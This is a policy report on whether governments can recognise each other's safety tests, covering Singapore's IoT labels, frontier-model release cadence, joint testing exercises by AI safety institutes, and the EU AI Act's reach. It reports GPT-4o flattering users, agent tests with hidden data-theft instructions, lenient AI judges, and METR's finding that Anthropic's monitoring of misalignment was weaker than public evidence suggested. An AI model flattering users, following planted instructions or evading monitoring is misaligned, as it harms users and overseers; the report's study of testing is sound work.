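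CSA's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT Publication No. 2 Scheme Specifications* (2025) requires makers of Level 1 devices to avoid universal default passwords, give people a way to report weaknesses, and keep the software up to date. Level 2 adds the rest of a European standard's mandatory requirements. At both levels an approved laboratory reviews the maker's declaration and evidence but doesn't test the device. Level 3 adds requirements for how the maker develops its products. It also adds an automated scan of the software for known flaws, which takes three to five working days. At Level 4 the laboratory also tries to break into the device.

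The label combines a version check with a commitment to supply security updates. At Level 3 the maker submits digital fingerprints of the files that the laboratory scans, so the scan applies to one version. The label stays on the device through later updates. It lasts as long as the maker supplies security updates, up to three years, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore announces IoT cybersecurity labeling scheme*. A maker that stopped updating its products would lose the label, whereas under Common Criteria an update takes a product outside its certificate.

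Singapore has matched its levels with five other countries' schemes.

| Partner | What the partner requires | Matching level in Singapore | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Finnish Cybersecurity Label | 3 | Signed 2021 |
| Germany | IT Security Label | 2 | Signed 2022 |
| South Korea | IoT security certificate, Basic level | 3 | Signed October 2024 |
| United Kingdom | Compliance with the UK law on product security | 1 | In effect January 2026 |
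| Japan | First level of its JC-STAR label | 1, in part | In effect June 2026 |

The matching lets countries cooperate without agreeing on how strict to be. Britain checks only the basics, so CSA's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers* equates British compliance with Level 1, and a British product still needs the laboratory scan to reach Level 3. Even the lowest-level requirements can differ. Japan's economy ministry signed an agreement on first-level labels (METI's *Memorandum of Cooperation*, 2026), but a Singapore label meets only some of the Japanese criteria, according to IPA's *Regarding Mutual Recognition Application for Singapore CLS & JC-STAR*. The applicant can skip those checklist items but must show that the product meets the rest.

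Recognition also stops after one step. A company can use a Finnish label to get a Singapore label, but it can't then use that Singapore label to apply for a German one. Britain's medicines regulator has a similar rule against approvals that relied on somebody else's review.

By October 2025 the CSA had received applications for more than 950 products and labelled over 800 of them, according to its *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom*. According to an interview in Cybersecurity Magazine, the agency judges the scheme by how many products are labelled, whether they move to higher levels, and how many consumers know about the label. These measures show that firms find the label worth having, but they don't measure whether criminals break into labelled cameras less often. The CSA warns that a labelled product can still be hacked, and it can review or remove a label if a product falls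 short of what its maker declared.

### Five months of Claude releases

Frontier models change faster than most of the products these systems cover. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 by September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The table applies Britain's time limits for reviewing medicines to Fable 5, had a country started its review on the day of release. It also includes the median FDA review time for an AI medical device in 2024.

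| Date | Anthropic's releases | A review that began on 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 | Day 0 |
| 8 August | | The 60-day route ends |
| By September | Mythos 5.1 | |
| 27 September | | The 110-day route ends |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Day 153 |
| 18 November | | The FDA's median review of 162 days ends |
| 5 January 2027 | | Britain's 210-day national timetable ends |

Fable 5 would have been approved in the country for 93 days on the 60-day route, or 43 days on the 110-day route, before Fable 5.2 replaced it. If the review had taken as long as the FDA's median, the country would have approved Fable 5 nine days after Fable 5.2 came out. It would then have had to review Fable 5.2, and a 110-day review would run until 27 February 2027.

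These dates make the procedure look better than it would have been in practice, because on 9 June no foreign regulator had published an assessment of Fable 5 to rely on. Testers outside the United States would also have lost access for part of June, when the export controls led Anthropic to switch the model off.

Slow approval would still have some value. Developers often keep selling an older model alongside the new one, and a bank that wants predictable behaviour may prefer a version that has been on the market for months. A country could require its banks and hospitals to use approved versions and leave other users free to choose. But this rule would do little to stop attackers from using the newest model, because they would not wait for approval.

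### Changes without a new name

The product changes more often than the release dates suggest. People use a model together with filters that block dangerous requests, a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message) and tools such as web search. A developer can change any of these parts in an afternoon, and can also train the model a little further, without changing the model's name.

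In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and found that it had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. It later said that its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good, while some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Its release process had no test for flattery. A month later xAI reported that an unauthorised edit to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok had made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A foreign government could not have learned of either problem from a certificate issued for GPT-4o or Grok the week before the change.

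A change made without a new version name can have a larger effect than a new version. A model that can only write text may explain how to attack a computer network, but with a tool for running programs it can carry out part of the attack. If a developer loosens a filter to stop it blocking harmless questions, some harmful ones may get through. A government that had tested the model with the old filter would need to know about the change, and today it would often depend on the developer to tell it.

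Version codes like those for vehicles could be an inexpensive remedy. A developer could assign a code to each combination of model, filters, system prompt and tools, and change it whenever any of them changed. Test results would include the code, so AISI and any foreign regulator reading its report could tell whether the product on sale was the one AISI had tested. The code would not make the product safer, but without something like it, regulators can hardly recognise each other's test results, because they cannot tell which version was tested.

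A change plan could then cover routine adjustments. As a hypothetical example, a regulator might let a developer retrain its filter for cyberattack requests as often as it liked, provided that each new version still blocked 99% of a fixed set of test requests and that the regulator could replace the set when attackers learned to get around the filter. The plan would not cover a more capable model or a new tool that let the model act on outside computers.

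### Recognising the developer's process

If reviewing each version takes too long, a country could recognise the developer's safety process and leave the individual models to the developer. The FDA has tried something similar for medical software. In 2017 it chose nine companies for a pilot that, one official told RAPS, was meant to replace occasional reviews with continuous oversight, drawing on what the agency learned about each company. A company that proved it developed software well would get a shorter review of each product, or none.

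The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports that staff learned more from data on how a company's processes performed over time, such as defects, complaints and reversed updates, than from its written procedures. They collected 250 such measures. But they found that even among moderate-risk devices, an appraisal of the company could not in every case replace checks of each device's clinical performance and cybersecurity. These checks were particularly valuable for riskier and more novel devices.

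The FDA asked its reviewers to use appraisals of companies in place of some of the usual software documents. A bare statement that the company had passed could work if reviewers were not expected to look further, and so could a detailed report. Short summaries worked worst because they raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. This matters for mutual recognition because a foreign regulator would nearly always be in that position.

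The pilot's weaknesses make its verdict less than final. It was small, partly because federal paperwork rules apply once an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people. The FDA could not require companies to provide extra information, and it concluded that it would need a new law to go further. In *Digital Health Precertification*, Silverman, a former head of the FDA's device compliance office, argues that the idea should be reconsidered with more support from Congress.

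The main argument for process recognition is that new versions come out so quickly. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic released a new version roughly every 77 days. At that pace, a three-year process certificate, like a carmaker's, would cover about 14 versions. An audit can also examine what no test of a finished model will reveal, such as how well a company guards the model's weights and whether its safety staff can stop a release. Several countries could also share one audit. Canada or Switzerland might find it hard to staff a full test of every new model, but could lend two people to a joint inspection every year.

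But a firm can follow a sound process and still release a dangerous model, because a process directs staff to look for problems that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI followed its procedure with GPT-4o, and the procedure had no step that would have caught the fault. Frontier models are also novel by definition, and the FDA found individual checks most useful for novel products. A mistake may also be permanent, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back. A carmaker, or a developer that runs a model on its own servers, can restore the previous version.

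Process recognition would also make a mid-sized country more dependent. To audit Anthropic or OpenAI, inspectors need access to staff, records and computers in California. An American auditor or agency is more likely to get that access than a foreign government, so other countries would probably be relying on American judgement about American companies. With model testing, a second tester can at least try to reproduce the result, if the developer grants access.

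Regulation 156 offers the most promising pattern because it requires both an audit of the maker and an approval of the product. If AI rules followed this pattern, a country would accept a recognised audit as enough for small changes, but would want the model itself tested when a release was likely to be more dangerous than the last. It is hard to decide which releases those are, because computing power is an imperfect guide and the developer has an interest in calling every change minor. A regulator could require the developer to report all changes, including those released without a new name, and choose which to examine, as aviation authorities do with a new aircraft. The regulator should also examine a few supposedly minor changes at random, since a developer may play down a change, as Boeing did with MCAS.

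A test repeated for every version of a model would have to be short. Singapore's laboratories scan a device in under a week because they look only for known flaws, and a similar scan could be run on each new version. A search for unknown dangers takes longer. If it took 60 days and the next version came out 77 days after the last, the results would be out of date 17 days after testing finished, unless testers could start before release.

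## Can one government rely on another's tests of a frontier model?

A government that cannot test each version of a frontier model before the next one replaces it might rely on another government's results. Canada, for example, could decide whether its hospitals should use a new model based on an AISI report. Britain relies on foreign drug assessments in much the same way, but it receives the foreign regulator's full file from the drug company. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent file for frontier models, and their attempts at joint testing show how much it would have to contain.

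### What the file would have to contain

Suppose AISI reported that a model had solved 20% of a set of hacking tasks. A Canadian official who wanted to rely on that figure would need:

- The exact version of the model, together with its filters, system prompt and tools.
- The tools and effort the testers used. Testers give a model software, instructions and a limited number of attempts, and a model can fail because they gave it too little.
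- The safeguards that were switched on. With the filters off, the test measures what an attacker could do after getting round them or stealing the model's weights. With the filters on, it measures what an ordinary user can get.
- The raw results, meaning the logs of each step the model took. Without them the official cannot tell whether the model failed because the task was too hard or because the test computer was faulty.
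- The confidential evidence behind the report, such as the developer's records of how it monitors its own models.

The number of attempts allowed can alone greatly change a test result. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on one attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 20% and ten attempts, that is 89%. One institute could correctly report 20% and another 89% for the same model on the same task. The higher figure matters more if an attacker can keep trying.

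### The joint testing exercises

The main evidence on how well governments' tests agree comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public testing bodies set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UK AISI (2026). Switzerland is not a member. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the United Kingdom became the network's coordinator when it changed its name.

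Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have published three joint testing exercises. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes the first. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers languages, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers AI agents. The languages exercise was first published in February 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), and the agents exercise in July 2025.

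| | Pilot (2024) | Languages (2025) | Agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models on fraud and data leaks, two more on hacking |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, a multilingual test of ability | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks; 119 hacking tasks |
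| Languages | Fourteen in the multilingual test | Ten | Nine for fraud and data leaks |
| Participants | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, United Kingdom | The same nine as for languages |
| Largest disagreement | 9.4 points between two institutes on one test | AI judge and human reviewers differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese | AI judge and human reviewers differed on up to 41% of tasks |

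In the pilot, the three institutes gave Llama 3.1 405B the same maths test after showing it eight worked examples. The American team scored it at 96.4%, the British at 94.8% and the Singaporean at 89.9%. Singapore's error rate was nearly three times the American one. Anyone can download the model, so unequal access could not explain the differences. The teams shared their code and logs, and found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and used different methods to pick the final answer from the model's text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

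The gap on the reading test came instead from the instructions each team gave the model. The model had to answer questions about a passage, including some that the passage did not answer. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. On a standard measure of accuracy, the model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in the Singaporean and 73.3 in the British. Nobody had made a mistake, so debugging could not close this gap. A regulator would have to decide how much effort a tester should put into getting the best performance from a model, and would need to know how much the foreign tester had made.

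The pilot teams met weekly and could read one another's transcripts. A regulator given only the 89.9% figure could not have known it was wrong.

### Judging answers in ten languages

In the languages exercise, Singapore ran the tests, and staff at each institute judged answers in languages they knew. The prompts asked for help with violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy breaches or copyright violations, or tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Vij and colleagues do not say which model scored higher, so a regulator could not use the figures to choose between them.

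Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against prompts designed to trick the model. The Korean team found 127 such prompts on which the model's English and Korean answers differed in substance. Of these, 98 worked only in Korean and 29 only in English. A regulator in Seoul that relied on an English-language test would have missed the 98 Korean-only failures.

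The institutes also used another AI model as a judge, since people cannot read every answer to a large test. Its ratings differed from the human reviewers' on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 15% in Telugu. The most common disagreements occurred when the tested model began with a warning but then supplied the harmful information, and the AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

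Human reviewers were also inconsistent. Four Korean reviewers disagreed in several cases, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Translation added to the problem. One English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds innocent. Canadian staff who reviewed the Cantonese answers judged them by Canadian law and the norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did so.

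These results suggest that governments could share some tests more easily than others. A hacking task is the same in Ottawa as in London, but whether a model should refuse a question about copyright depends partly on the country and the language, so a government would have more reason to test that itself. Neither the languages exercise nor the agents exercise covered German or Italian, which most Swiss people speak.

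### Testing agents

An agent is a model that plans and carries out tasks with software tools, and testers have more to disagree about when they test one. In the agents exercise's tasks on fraud and data leaks, testers typically asked the agent to find a fake passport, or hid an instruction to steal private data in a file it had to read. Depending on the language, one model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks and the other in 14% to 35%.

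With only 156 tasks in each language, each run once, some of that variation is due to chance. A pass rate of 46%, the first model's average, has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way on 156 tasks. Two countries running the test separately could get 42% and 50% with the same model and method.

Two AI judges also graded the agents' behaviour. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, and both were usually more lenient. One judge's output described an agent starting a harmful task but labelled the behaviour an "outright refusal". The human reviewers also found some cases hard to judge, such as whether an agent should send a patient's personal details to a doctor without removing the name.

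AISI, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Staff from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The two models each had ten attempts at every task. The testers then changed one setting at a time, and most changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could process produced almost no extra successes, and removing one of its tools did not significantly change the success rate.

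The exception was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. On one of the two sets of tasks, Model E's average score fell by about 39% as testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15. Seah and colleagues say in their detailed analysis that higher temperatures hurt Model E and had little effect on Model F, but they say the opposite in their list of key findings. A foreign regulator who read only the key findings would choose the wrong settings for both models.

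Results also varied when the settings stayed the same. On 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier set, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Faults in the test environment added to the uncertainty. One task required a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, and both models failed it all ten times. Another named the wrong file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's, though a more capable model could probably have worked around them.

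Most of the errors that the institutes traced made the models look less capable or better behaved than they were. Singapore's maths score came out too low, faulty computers blocked solutions that might have worked, and lenient AI judges let harmful behaviour pass, though in Mandarin both judges were stricter than the humans. This pattern suggests that a regulator can act quickly when a foreign test finds that a model can do something dangerous, but should ask for the logs and an account of the testing effort before treating a model as safe because a test found nothing.

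### Testing before release

All the models that the institutes named in their joint exercises were already public. Testing a model before its release is harder, because the developer decides who sees it. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave the developers their findings before release.

Those tests show that two governments could once examine the same unreleased model, but they are weak evidence that the two could do so now. Neither the languages report nor the agents report lists the United States among the participants, although the hacking tests used software from the American centre. In a February 2026 statement on the network's work, NIST (2026) promised that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. AISI's access is also less secure than it was, because Anthropic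 reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1.

Even with access to a model, outsiders may not see the evidence that matters most. In October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of one section of a risk report by Anthropic (METR 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, more because the models' abilities were limited than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

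METR had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign regulator with only the public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. Running its own tests on the released model would not have helped much, because testing a model does not show how well a company monitors its own internal use of it.

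The regulator could instead rely on the reviewer's judgement. METR was able to publish which way the secret evidence had moved its judgement without publishing the evidence itself, and a government that trusted METR could use that. But the government would be trusting a private body that sees only what the developer agrees to show it. Short summaries were also inadequate for reviewers in the FDA's software pilot.

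The regulator's other option is to demand the underlying evidence. Drug companies hand over such evidence because they want to sell their drugs, but an AI developer has more reason to refuse. Records of how it catches misbehaving models could help someone evade the monitoring, and each additional government that holds them could leak them. A regulator could reduce that risk by sending two officials to read the files at the company's offices and take away only their notes.

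### The UK–Canada partnership

In October 2026 the United Kingdom and Canada entered a partnership that aims for interoperable AI standards "to enable recognition". Interoperable standards need not be identical, but each country should be able to use results obtained under the other's standard. The two countries are well placed to try this because they have worked together in the languages and agents exercises, neither is home to one of the leading developers, and both depend on American suppliers.

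Aiming for standards that enable recognition does not oblige Canada to accept an AISI result or Britain to accept a Canadian one, and each government remains free to repeat any test. Before either could rely on the other's tests, they would need to agree on which tests count, what goes into the file, and whether a developer's confidential evidence can be shared between the two countries. They would also need to decide what happens when a developer changes the model after a test or gives only one institute access.

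At first, recognition would probably consist mostly of Canada accepting British results. AISI ran the hacking tests in the agents exercise, while Canada contributed to the analysis. If Canada accepted British results on hacking and concentrated on testing in French and other languages its people use, both sides would gain something, and Canada would keep staff who can read a test log critically. The partnership would not help with a model that neither country's institute is allowed to access.

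### Three proposals for recognition

The simplest route researchers have suggested from shared testing to recognition is a mutual recognition agreement for AI. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (Kulothungan and Gupta, 2025) proposes that governments agree on common criteria for assessing safety, so that other markets could recognise a model approved under the EU's AI Act. It also proposes standard documentation for models, a global system for reporting incidents, and separate agreements that would let data cross borders where each side accepts the other's privacy law.

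The proposal takes up a few bullet points in a paper on AI in general, which does not test it on a real model or a pair of regulators. It fits frontier models badly, because the EU issues no certificate for them that another country could recognise. It makes more sense for products that need conformity assessment, such as medical AI. The most useful part for frontier models is the call for standard documentation, which could establish which version a foreign institute had tested.

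In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a plan that begins with national testing institutes. The institutes would test the same generation of models, share what they learn and agree on the best steps for testing a particular danger. Each government would then write those steps into its own rules, making them a common standard. Later, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safeguards and inspects nuclear sites, would check that countries and companies kept to the standard. To encourage countries to join, supplier states would sell advanced AI chips only to those that complied. Belfield expects developers to welcome common tests, since they do not want to supply the same information a dozen times in slightly different forms.

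The early steps have gone roughly as Belfield hoped. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network set out areas of agreement and open questions on automated testing. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents this work as part of a new focus on the science of evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), issued in July under the network's initials, NAAIMES, offers best practice, including how to define the purpose of an evaluation and choose the tests. This is advice, however, and Belfield's standard would exist only once governments had adopted it in their own regimes. Britain has no law on frontier models to which it could add the steps.

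Common practice would still have limits even if countries adopted it. Two countries that follow the same steps can get different scores, as the maths test showed, and they can share a mistaken assumption, as aviation regulators did about how quickly pilots would react. Belfield's plan also assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on ever more computing power, and Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if it did not. A country that does not make its own chips would also face a new form of supply dependence, because the states that make them would decide who counted as compliant.

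Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose certifying whole jurisdictions instead of firms or models. An international organisation would check whether a country's oversight of AI met agreed standards. Member countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also restrict exports of specialised chips to those countries. The proposal is based on bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering. Belfield notes that it differs only in degree from an IAEA for AI, since the IAEA concentrates on individual facilities and projects.

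A mid-sized country has good reason to want certification of whole regulatory systems. Its officials could accept every model from a certified country without testing it, and the certificate would not go out of date whenever a developer released a new version. An inspector could examine lasting features of a system, such as whether the regulator can demand access, how many testers it employs, and whether it can stop a release.

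The United States would be hard to certify on those questions today because its review is voluntary. The organisation would then have to choose between lowering its standards and refusing to certify the country that makes most of the leading models. If it refused, Canada would have to ban products that its own companies rely on, and it is hard to imagine a Canadian government doing that. Certification could also give false comfort. The FAA would probably have passed almost any audit of national aviation authorities in 2017, the year it certified the Boeing 737 MAX.

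### What the 2026 index measures

Any scheme for certifying jurisdictions needs a way to compare them. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, attempts this in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study led by researchers from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge. They looked for public evidence about 24 countries, including Britain and Canada but not Switzerland, up to 31 August 2026. They answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and used the answers to place it in one of five tiers, from S down to D, on each of 22 indicators. They describe a country in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements".

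One indicator covers mutual recognition of certification, handling of disputes and cross-border enforcement. Fewer than 30% of the countries, so at most seven, reached tier S or A. That seems to be a measure of how many countries are ready to recognise each other's tests, but the scoring rules make it something else. To reach tier A, a country needs:

- a joint investigation, or similar cooperation on AI, with another country since 2024;
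- a ruling or official decision about a foreign AI provider since 2024;
- either a channel for cross-border complaints about AI or a compliance check on AI services from abroad.

None of these involves accepting a foreign certificate. The indicator does include two questions close to recognition, on whether the country's accreditation body belongs to an international recognition arrangement and whether its regulators have a cooperation agreement on AI. Those answers count only towards tier S, which requires a yes to all six of the indicator's questions. A country could therefore reach tier A without either, and would fall into tier D if it had only these two. The accreditation question also concerns laboratories and certifiers in general, so a country can answer yes even if nobody there can test a frontier model.

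Other indicators better show whether a country could use a foreign test. Fourteen of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies, standards work and shared evaluation methods. Only seven had such arrangements for exchanging information about AI risks across borders and holding joint exercises. Fewer than 40% had them for testing AI systems through simulated attacks, evaluating whole systems and auditing safety.

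The method probably understates what some governments can do. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the public sources they listed, and testing institutes keep much of their work confidential. The cut-off date also excludes the UK–Canada partnership. The World Internet Conference recommends that governments start by exchanging methods and testing models jointly, and only gradually explore recognising each other's results. Countries without their own testers would struggle even with the first stage, because they would have nobody to catch errors such as a score of 89.9% that should have been 96.2%.

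## How far do the EU's AI rules reach, and could an agreement cover frontier models?

A country without its own testers can still benefit from rules made elsewhere. If a developer improves a model's security to satisfy the EU's AI Office and sells the same model everywhere, users in Toronto and Zurich also get the more secure version, although neither Canada nor Switzerland has signed an agreement. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread of rules and set out the conditions for it in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). The benefiting country spends nothing, but a company can stop selling the same version everywhere whenever it likes, and the AI Office is not obliged to accept a British or Canadian test.

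### How the Brussels effect works

EU rules spread in two ways. Companies may follow them outside the EU, which Bradford calls the de facto effect, or foreign governments may pass laws modelled on them, which she calls the de jure effect. In an interview in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) gave five conditions for the de facto effect.

1. The regulator has a market so large that few global companies can afford to leave it.
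2. It has the institutions and expertise to write rules and enforce them.
3. It is willing to make those rules strict, because a company that already meets a stricter rule elsewhere has nothing to change.
4. The people or things it regulates cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they live, but capital can go to another country, so the effect is stronger for food safety or privacy than for finance.
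5. The company cannot easily separate its European business from the rest. The obstacle may be legal (a global merger cannot go ahead in one country and fail in another), technical, or the cost of running two production lines.

Companies that could apply different standards in different markets sometimes choose a single one, because they want a uniform brand or don't want to tell Americans that Europeans get better protection.

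Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, used these conditions to make a forecast for the AI Act, then still a proposal. In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it compares the profit from selling its European version everywhere with the profit from a separate version for other countries. The European version may sell less well abroad, and each extra customer may add to the cost of complying. A separate version means building and maintaining two products and checking the second against other countries' rules.

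Suppose a chatbot company would lose $50m a year outside Europe if it followed an EU rule everywhere. If avoiding that loss required training a second model for $200m, the company would probably sell the European version everywhere, especially since it would replace the model within a year or so. If it could comply by switching off one feature for European accounts, at a cost of $1m, it would keep the feature everywhere else. These figures are invented, but retraining a model does cost more than changing a setting. Tesla made a Europe-only change of the second kind after a 2018 rule change, when it reduced Autopilot's functions there through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

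### One model, many features

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast three months before the launch of ChatGPT, when the Commission's proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. They thought a de facto effect was likely for some of these models, depending on whether the final law covered them, how large the market for high-risk uses became, and whether developers had to make changes as early as the training stage. The final law covers these models, but some of its duties are much easier than others for a developer to confine to Europe.

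| Duty or restriction | Can a developer confine it to the EU? | What users elsewhere get |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model for dangerous abilities | Hardly, if it sells the same model everywhere | A tested model, though its filters may differ |
| Protecting the model's weights from theft | No, because a thief needs only one copy | The same protection |
| Following a copyright policy in training | Only by training a second model | The same model |
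| Publishing a summary of training content | No, because anyone can read it | The summary |
| Reporting serious incidents to the AI Office | Yes | Nothing, unless their own regulator asks |
| Withholding or delaying a feature | Yes | The feature, on the original date |

Other countries therefore benefit most from the EU duties that concern the model itself and least from the duties to give regulators information. For example, Canadian and German users get the same model weights, but Canadian officials do not receive the incident reports that developers file under the EU rules.

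It is hard to tell how much of a frontier model's security or testing is due to EU rules. Developers had their own safety frameworks before the AI Act, and the think tank CSIS found the same four measures recurring in American and international rules. If OpenAI tests whether a model can help with weapons and then sells that model everywhere, the Act may have made the tests more thorough, or OpenAI may have run the same ones anyway.

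### Market, enforcement and strictness

Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the global AI market and expected multinational companies to stay. They mostly have. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for Britain. Britain got the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability, without delay.

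The study does not isolate the AI Act's effect. Most of the period it covers came before August 2025, when the Act's duties on general-purpose models began. Britain has no equivalent law and still had delays, so some of Europe's delays probably have other causes, such as the data protection rules that Britain kept when it left the EU. Euronews (2026) gives the usual explanations as the AI Act, data protection law and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest platforms.

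The EU's capacity to enforce its rules is less certain. Before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The American aviation office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 people for that one manufacturer, which was too few. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford.

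How strict regulation is depends on politics as well as on the text of the law. The forecast that the United States would not regulate more strictly than the EU has held so far for frontier models, since federal review is voluntary. But the EU has come under pressure to relax its rules. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* describes a Commission proposal to let AI developers rely on "legitimate interest" when they process personal data, which the privacy campaigner Max Schrems called the "biggest attack" on Europeans' digital rights in years. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that when the Commission announced an €890m fine on Google under the DMA, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A company that expects Brussels to back down has less reason to apply EU rules anywhere, including in Europe.

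### What Europe gets late

The documented delays mostly concern products built on models. In TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, the only example of a developer withholding a model itself is Meta, which released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe in April 2025. The other examples are services. Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, arrived nine months late and at first in only eight member states.

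In the clearest recent case, Apple launched its new Siri in September 2026 without making it available on iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU, though British users got it, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. Mac users in the EU also got it, so the AI model cannot be the obstacle. Apple objects to the DMA, which requires it to open its platforms to competitors. The company says regulators want it to give rival AI systems almost unlimited access to users' devices, including the power to read messages and make purchases. A spokesperson replied that the decision to withhold Siri was Apple's alone, according to iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*.

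Siegmann and Anderljung anticipated this in 2022, suggesting that the DMA and its companion law on online content might affect how large companies deploy AI in Europe more than the AI Act would. They also expected much of the DMA to have little de facto effect outside the EU, because a company can easily offer different terms in different places. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) reported that Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots were also largely missing from the EU by October 2026.

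Consumer and privacy groups, including BEUC and noyb, respond to complaints about delay by saying that developers should build products that protect their users. Britons got the new Siri on their phones at once, and only British rules applied to it, not the EU's rules on competing assistants, which might create or prevent risks. The Brussels effect will not protect countries outside the EU from a harmful feature if developers can withhold it from the EU alone.

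### When governments copy

Siegmann and Anderljung give four reasons why governments copy EU laws. A government may think the EU's law is good, the EU may promote it in negotiations and standards bodies, companies that already comply may lobby for the same rules at home, or the EU may make trade conditional on it. Bradford adds that EU laws are easy to copy because they are detailed and available in many languages, which suits countries with few specialist lawyers.

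By 2022, six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, had adopted rules similar to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They had an incentive, because the Commission can find a country's privacy law adequate and let personal data flow there freely. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), a critical account from a Washington think tank, argues that governments copy EU rules more from fear of losing access to the EU market than from shared values.

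That pressure is weaker for frontier AI because the AI Act has no procedure for rewarding a country that copies its rules on general-purpose models. Copying the rules may also change little in practice. More than a dozen countries followed the EU's 1985 law on liability for faulty products, but the law led to little litigation even within the EU. The academic article *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* treats the EU governments' claim that the Act "can set a global standard" as self-congratulation.

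### Who must comply outside the EU

Many foreign developers have a legal duty to comply with the Act, apart from any commercial reason to do so. Article 2, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, extends the Act beyond the EU for general-purpose models as well as AI systems. The provider can be a company, a public body or an individual.

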